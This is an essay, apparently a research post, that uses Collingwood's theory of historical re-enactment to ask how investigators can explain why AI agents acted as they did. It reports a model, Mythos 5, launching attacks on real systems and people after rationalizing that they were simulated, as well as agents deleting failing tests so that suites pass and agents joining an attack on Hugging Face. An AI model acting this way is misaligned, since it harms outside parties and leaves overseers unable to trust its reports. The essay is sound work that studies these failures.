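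All the invalid arguments the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits motivated reasoning, but we should expect some imbalance when the maintainer is real, because a model needs invalid arguments only to reach the false conclusion. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence of it, since they all judged the same maintainer.

In Anthropic's PyPI experiment, one flat statement stopped the original plan, while AISI's 16 edits had no visible effect. Where the text was placed may explain some of this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and ran the model for a few turns, whereas AISI put its edits in a long summary and gave the model up to 50 turns to get past them. The effect of Anthropic's scope reminders faded, so we would expect something similar here.

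Anthropic's analysis of the UK incident, also from October, makes the 0% look less reassuring. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in one experiment the model continued in 98% of cases after being told it was harming people. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Other models show the same mismatch between words and conduct as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of Järviniemi and colleagues' study often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. In the runs where they attacked, models considered harm to real people in their reasoning 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the other attacks,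 carelessness may be a better description than rationalization.

Both organisations ran these experiments with simulated tools, so a model that said its surroundings were simulated was now correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic had the same problem with new exercises it built to resemble the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but never while stating that both the systems and the people were real. The original incidents avoid this problem because their targets were real, but there are few such incidents.

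### Looking for the cause in training

Knowing why Mythos 5 carried on in this run wouldn't explain how it came to reason this way. Anthropic looked for a cause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for successful results. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, we would expect it to become more common. Instead, milder forms of it fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's attempts early in this stage to 2.0% near the end.

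Anthropic also looked for attempts in which the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of attempts, mostly in computer tasks that a flaw had made unsolvable. The model was right that these tasks were simulated. One plausible explanation, which Anthropic presents only as a possibility, is that since much of the model's training took place in simulations, it learned to assume one whenever it was unsure.

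Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. Late in training, Opus 5 used the simulation excuse more often than Mythos 5 on the relevant computer tasks (0.21% compared with 0.14%), yet its reasoning was much less biased in later tests. In those same tests, older models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored somewhat worse for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, but they took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs in Anthropic's simulated security exercises. A high score for biased reasoning therefore can't fully explain what made Mythos 5 unusual. The models also trained on different mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to attribute a difference between them to any one part of training.

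The closest thing to a cause is that Anthropic left a set of tasks out of the released model's training. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model gets a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls the omission a mistake.

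A later experiment supports that judgment. Anthropic took a version of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, whose median score for biased reasoning was 6 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. Further training with more tasks of this kind lowered the score to 2, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4. The omission therefore helps explain why the released model was worse than it could have been. It doesn't explain where the bias came from, because the model already had it midway through training.

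Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesize that alignment training affected Mythos 5's answers to direct questions more than its conduct during long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because it would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

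## How this differs from reconstructing a past person's reasoning

Historians work out the reasons of people they can't question, often from a handful of documents. Anthropic could run Mythos 5 again from action 67 with different evidence, but historians can't rerun Julius Caesar's decision to begin a civil war in 49 BC by leading his army across the river Rubicon. Yet historians write fairly confidently about why Caesar crossed, while Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why Mythos 5 carried on. Collingwood's theory of re-enactment tries to explain what could justify the historians' confidence.

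### The inside of an event

In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood separates the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is what we can describe as the movement of bodies, such as Caesar and his soldiers crossing the Rubicon on a certain date. The inside is what we can describe only in terms of thought, such as Caesar's defiance of Republican law. A historian may start with the outside but has to go on to the thought, because an action consists of both.

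Collingwood says a historian has to think a past person's thought again to find it. His example is an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. To understand the edict rather than just translate it, the historian has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it and work out the emperor's options and the reasons for each. If they can follow his reasons through to the decision, they have re-enacted it. They also judge the reasoning as they go, noticing mistakes as they would in an argument of their own.

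Collingwood thought that reconstructing a past person's reasoning was a different kind of inquiry from science. A scientist explains an event by finding a law for events of its kind. A historian who understands how Napoleon came to dominate revolutionary France learns nothing more about it from hearing that similar things have happened elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crowds in Rome that cheer whenever white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel. An observer could predict the next cheer without knowing that the smoke announces a new pope. Similarly, a programmer who knows only that an agent deletes failing tests 62% of the time could predict how often it will delete them without knowing why.

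Critics in the 1950s took the word "inside" literally and accused Collingwood of giving historians telepathic powers. Like other recent scholars, Devanny (1997) argues in *History and hermeneutics* that re-enactment is a condition that any understanding of a past action has to meet, not a method. The historian still has to reach that understanding by inference from evidence.

A record of an AI system's activations is a list of numbers describing physical states. In Collingwood's sense, it belongs to the outside of the event until someone works out which thought, if any, the numbers represent. The same misreading is easy to make here because activations are physically inside the machine.

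### Reasonable acts and actual reasons

In 1942 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that historians rely on general laws just as scientists do, even if they don't mention them. William Dray drew on Collingwood to answer him. On Dray's account, we explain an action by showing that it was the thing to do in the agent's situation. Hempel replied that this doesn't show why the agent did it. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the two patterns:

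| Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|
| The agent was in a situation of kind C | The agent was in a situation of kind C |
| | The agent was rational at the time |
| In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x | Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x |
| Therefore the agent did x | Therefore the agent did x |

Dray's second premise is a norm, and it would still be true if the agent had acted differently. Hempel replaces it with a claim about what rational agents do, and adds the premise that this agent was rational.

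Hempel was right that Dray's version has a gap. In the invented 600-run experiment, showing the agent that the test was current hardly changed how often it deleted the test. So even if the original test was outdated and deleting it was reasonable, that explains almost nothing about why the agent deleted it.

Hempel's version also has a gap, because its premises can all be true while the reason it gives is wrong. A rational agent that would probably delete an outdated test may have deleted it to make the suite pass. Davidson addresses this problem by requiring that a reason cause the act.

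Historians who side with Dray can still use generalizations. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), an overview of his work, warns against assuming that anyone who uses a generalization has accepted Hempel's model. But a historian who generalizes about what Caesar would probably do can't measure that probability, because Caesar stood at the Rubicon with an army only once. An investigator can measure it for a language model by running the same prompt many times.

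### Skinner's rule

In his 1969 essay "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas", the historian Quentin Skinner argued that we can't say people in the past meant or did something if they could never have been brought to accept that description as correct. For example, a historian shouldn't credit the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua with a view on the separation of powers, because that doctrine came later. Skinner allowed that an observer may explain someone's behaviour more fully than they could, as long as the explanation doesn't depend on concepts they didn't have.

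Skinner's rule is hard to apply to language models because they are easy to persuade. In one of the experiments with planted concepts, a model sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An investigator's description of the deleted test might satisfy the rule merely because the model accepted the investigator's suggestion.

A model may also reject a true description. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrongly explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, might well have denied using the two parallel paths that researchers found. Skinner's rule arguably doesn't apply to the two paths, since they are a mechanism and not something the model meant. But then the rule can't help an investigator decide between the model's explanation and the researchers'.

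Anachronism is also less of a danger, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has most of the concepts an investigator is likely to use. It makes more sense to limit explanations to the information the system had than to the concepts it had. If the company had a private policy against deleting tests, and nothing in the run mentioned it, an investigator shouldn't say the agent defied it.

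### Objections to re-enactment

Collingwood insisted that a historian who follows Plato's argument has the same thought as Plato, not just a similar one. He imagined an objector who grants that Euclid and a later thinker grasp the same truth, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The objector says there are still two acts of grasping it, by different people at different times.

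Collingwood's reply begins with a single thinker. Someone who thinks "the angles are equal" for five seconds performs one act of thought, and counting it as five acts or twenty would be arbitrary. If their attention wanders for three seconds and then returns, they resume the same act. He saw no reason why an interval should matter between two minds if it doesn't matter within one.

That last step is weak because a person whose attention wandered can remember what they were thinking, but Euclid's reader has no memory of Euclid's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an easier reading, on which the historian and the agent share the content of a thought, as two people do when they recite the same syllogism. This is close to what the objector already granted, but it's enough for most purposes. A historian needs to get the emperor's argument right, with the same premises leading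 to the same decision, but doesn't need to settle whether there was one act of thinking or two.

Another objection is that people do a great deal without reasoning about it. Collingwood restricted history to acts that people perform on purpose and left impulses and feelings to psychology, which critics think makes history far too rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that he was distinguishing two ways of studying the past and wasn't telling historians what to leave out.

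A historian has to find out whether a particular act was reasoned. Collingwood wrote that one feels inclined to say some early Roman emperors must have had a policy, although we can't discover what it was. He counted this as a failed reconstruction, but it would look the same to the historian if the emperor had no policy at all.

Finally, past agents may have reasoned by standards that the historian rejects. Collingwood imagined a man who won't cross a mountain range because he fears the devils in it. Even a historian who knows that the only dangers are snow, wolves and the like has to include the devils to follow the man's reasoning, because they were part of the situation as he understood it.

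Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, denied that one civilization could understand another, even its mathematics. Marion (2009) explains in *Some Remarks on Collingwood and Relativism* that Collingwood thought this view would make history impossible. Collingwood answered that we do understand other cultures, by rethinking their thoughts. He added in his writings on anthropology that this rethinking has to start from something similar in ourselves.

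Collingwood accepted that we won't always find a past person's reasoning. In an Icelandic saga, a lawyer called Njal uses second sight to advise his friends. Collingwood was willing to suppose that this was a sound way of thinking that had become habitual. But if the people who had the habit weren't aware of it, we can't revive it at will and can only collect reports of second sight.

### What each investigator has to work with

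| | Historian | Investigator of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Running the decision again | Impossible | Often possible, if the model and transcript survive |
| Questioning the agent | Impossible for the long dead | Fresh copies, as many times as needed |
| The situation as the agent met it | Pieced together from what survives | Often the complete input |
| Internal states | None | Activations, recorded or recomputed |
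| Independent witnesses | Friends, enemies and officials with motives of their own | Outside records of what the system did, but nobody it confided in |
| The agent's past | A biography | Other runs, and training records if the developer shares them |
| Common ground | Bodies, needs, fears and a life among other people | A language, and much of what people have written in it |

The investigator seems much better placed than Collingwood's historian, but most of the investigator's advantages help answer a different question from the historian's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collingwood's *An Essay on Metaphysics* distinguishes several meanings of "cause". In one, a cause is someone's motive for a deliberate act. In another, which doctors and engineers usually mean, it's something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent something else. When the programmer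 edits an instruction and deletions fall sharply, the programmer has found a cause in the engineer's sense. Establishing whether it was also a motive takes further checks, such as whether the agent can use the same consideration in other decisions.

Rerunning a model isn't enough to re-enact its reasoning, because the model repeats the decision and the investigator may understand it no better afterwards. Collingwood says that someone who thinks what another person once thought isn't a historian unless they know they are doing so. If nobody understands the reruns, doing more of them just adds more decisions to explain. Collingwood called statistics "for the historian a good servant but a bad master", because figures help only if they lead to the thought behind the facts.

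Having the complete input is an advantage for re-enactment. When Collingwood reads Plato's argument in the *Theaetetus* that knowledge is more than sensation, he doesn't know which philosophers Plato was attacking, whereas the programmer can read every word the agent had read. This makes it much easier to picture the situation, but not to picture it as the agent did. A person reading a log of several hundred commands would probably notice the two failed edits, but nothing in the log shows how much weight the agent gave them.

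### Criticising a model's testimony

Collingwood thought people should be as critical of their own memories as historians are of their sources. Someone may clearly remember walking in a garden at night, struggling with a problem, but wrongly believe they had an idea then that came to them years later. Politicians make this mistake in their memoirs when they describe their old policies. The only protection is evidence from the time, such as a letter.

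A copy of the agent has the opposite problem from the politician. It may have no memory of the deletion beyond what it can compute from the transcript, but the transcript is evidence from the time. The copy can still make the politician's mistake of taking a later defence, here the one in the closing message, for the original reason. Ending the transcript before that message is like keeping the politician away from later speeches.

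Historians can compare Caesar's account of the civil war with Cicero's letters, and the two men had different motives for slanting the story. Ten copies of a model don't provide ten independent accounts, since they share the same weights and any bias from training.

Both people and AI systems can write explanations that are easy to follow. When a general writes that he retreated because his supplies had run out, readers can think through the decision themselves, and they have some grounds for trusting the account because generals do reason about supplies. People also get their own reasons wrong, as shoppers did when they explained their choices between identical stockings, but human minds do sometimes work the way people describe. A model learned to write explanations from human examples, so its account may read like human reasoning whatever process produced the act.

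In terms of likelihoods, let $R$ mean that the stated reasons really led to the act, and $T$ that a reader can follow the text as a chain of reasons. With invented figures:

| | $P(T \mid R)$ | $P(T \mid \text{not } R)$ | Ratio | Probability of $R$, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general's memoir | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| The model's explanation | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% |

If these figures are roughly right, being able to follow a model's reasoning is almost no evidence that its stated reasons led to the act. Failing to follow it is more informative, because the probability of an unintelligible explanation is 0.05 if the stated reasons led to the act and 0.1 if they didn't. An unintelligible explanation therefore lowers $R$ from 50% to 33%.

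When a transcript is hard to follow, the fault may also lie with the reader. Collingwood thought that historians who call a period a dark age because they can't make sense of it reveal the limits of their own minds. An investigator who can't follow a step should ask a specialist in the subject before treating the step as a sign of something hidden.

### Which entity is the agent?

"Why did Caesar cross the Rubicon?" is clearly about one person, but in "Why did the agent delete the test?", "the agent" could mean several things. It could be the model, whose weights are a file that thousands of people may be using at once, or the one run in which the deletion happened. Keeling and Street would add the character that the model was playing. It could also be a copy that someone restarts from the transcript to answer questions.

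On Collingwood's account of mind, the run is a better candidate for the agent than the weights are. He held that a mind is what it does, with no separate thing underneath its activities. He argued that nobody could study a mind completely at rest, as we can a machine. Researchers can examine a model's weights while they sit on a disk, so by his test the weights count as a machine. If anything here is an agent in his sense, it would have to be an activity, and the activity that led to the deletion was the run.

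Suppose an agent deletes a test in 31 of 50 reruns, in 20 because the test is old and in 11 because it needs the suite to pass. The agent then has no single reason for deleting the test across runs, though it may have one in each run. Saying that the test's age was 65% of the agent's reason would misdescribe every one of the 31 runs, because 65% is the share of deletions in which the agent acted on the test's age.

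The status of a copy is less clear. Collingwood's argument about wandering attention implies that a copy that follows the same reasoning resumes the run's act of thought. But so does a programmer who follows it, so this gives the copy no special authority as a witness. Collingwood also defended the idea of shared thoughts by denying that he and Euclid were like two typewriters, which can perform the same kind of act but not the same act. Two copies of a model on two servers seem much more like typewriters than he and Euclid were. A copy does have the run's tendencies, so it is a better guide to what the agent would do than to what the agent was thinking.

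A group's reasons can differ from those of its members. Collingwood allowed that we can study "the corporate mind (whatever exactly that phrase means)" of a community. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently joined because another agent had given them an assignment, whatever the group's main aim was. Investigators of the attack need to separate the group's aim from each agent's reasons for joining, as a historian of an army would separate the general's reasons for a campaign from a soldier's reasons for marching.

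### Training in place of a life

Historians who want to know whether Caesar was the sort of man to risk a war can look at how he had lived. Collingwood had a low opinion of biography as history because it runs from birth to death, while thought passes through a life "like sea-water through a stranded wreck". But he didn't deny that evidence from a life can be useful. One reason is that people remember what has happened to them and can act on it, so a man may risk a war partly because his rivals once humiliated him.

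Training shapes a model's behaviour but may leave nothing the model can remember. If training rewarded an agent for passing test suites, the rewards changed its weights. The agent may then delete failing tests without being able to consider that passing was once rewarded. The reward would explain the tendency, as a childhood illness might explain a limp, but it would not be the agent's reason for deleting the tests.

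Collingwood distinguished two ways the past can shape the present. In evolution, an old form disappears when a new one replaces it, whereas in history past thought survives because people can think it again, as they do with Greek mathematics. He counted teaching as at least a beginning of history, and gave the example of cats, which he believed learn to wash from their mothers.

Training appears to leave a model with both past thought that it can rethink and tendencies whose origins it cannot. A model can state Euclid's theorem, use it in a new problem and find the error in a bad proof, so that part of the past survives in roughly Collingwood's sense. A tendency to delete failing tests may be more like a trait left by evolution, and neither the model nor anyone else can rethink the process that produced it. An investigator can sensibly ask the model what it knows about Euclid, but needs training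 records or earlier versions of the model to learn where the tendency came from.

The tendency also may not last. Collingwood remarked that feudal barons behaved in fairly constant ways for as long as feudal society existed. Similarly, we may learn very little about the next version of a model from deletion rates measured on an earlier one.

### Can anyone re-enact a system's reasoning?

The case for extending Collingwood's account to AI systems starts from his belief that he and Plato shared an argument, one that could develop in either of their minds or in anyone else's. The arguments in a transcript are in human language and can be judged by human norms, since a reader can object that a premise is false or that a conclusion doesn't follow. Collingwood also didn't reserve thought for people. He called the belief that only humans think a superstition, and held that rationality is a matter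 of degree.

Some systems also respond to rules in a recognisable way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares understanding an action to understanding why a motorist stops at a traffic light, which requires knowing the traffic rules rather than a law of nature. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company much less often after Anthropic added a notice that access wasn't permitted, and it's natural to explain the change by what the notice meant.

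If re-enactment can succeed, investigators should treat a transcript much as a historian treats an emperor's edict. A bad argument would need explaining, since a reasoner normally has some reason to prefer good ones. A missing step might mean that the records are incomplete. Investigators' own view of what the situation called for would help them predict what the system does next.

Collingwood's work can also support the case for saying no. He says readers can understand a written thought only if their own experience is enough like the writer's for the thought to fit into it. People share very little experience with language models, even though they share a lot of text. Collingwood also required agents to know what they are trying to do while they do it, and nobody has shown that models know this.

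Someone could perfectly re-enact the reasoning in a model's text and still reconstruct the wrong process. For example, anyone who follows Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a sum will work through the schoolbook method, which the model didn't use.

If re-enactment can't succeed, the deletion is more like litmus paper turning pink, and the investigator should ask on what kinds of occasion it happens, using reruns, activations and training records. The feeling of having understood the agent would not be evidence, although it might still suggest an edit to try.

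Neither answer is right for everything a system does. Collingwood's restriction to deliberate acts helps separate the cases. He thought the intentions of military commanders were generally easy to understand, because a commander who takes an army into a country and engages its forces evidently means to defeat them. We can rethink Mythos 5's plan for publishing its package in the same way, step by step from what it did. There is much less evidence of why it carried on despite signs that the internet was real, or why it deleted the voucher test. For choices like these, rethinking the stated reasons gives the investigator a hypothesis, which still has to be tested by changing the evidence or the instructions.

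If Devanny is right that understanding an action requires re-enactment, repeated failure to re-enact one would also be informative. Suppose capable investigators have the complete records of the voucher run and still find no line of reasoning that leads to the deletion and holds up in reruns. Then they should take more seriously the possibility that the agent acted on no consideration at all.

We can re-enact bad reasoning because, as Collingwood notes, an argument we refute is still the same argument the person made. AISI's investigators could follow Mythos 5's argument that the maintainer was an AI agent and see why it fails. But rethinking such arguments can't explain why the model prefers them, because that preference isn't a step in any of them. Collingwood would have left that question to psychology. For Mythos 5, answering it requires access to the model and its training records.
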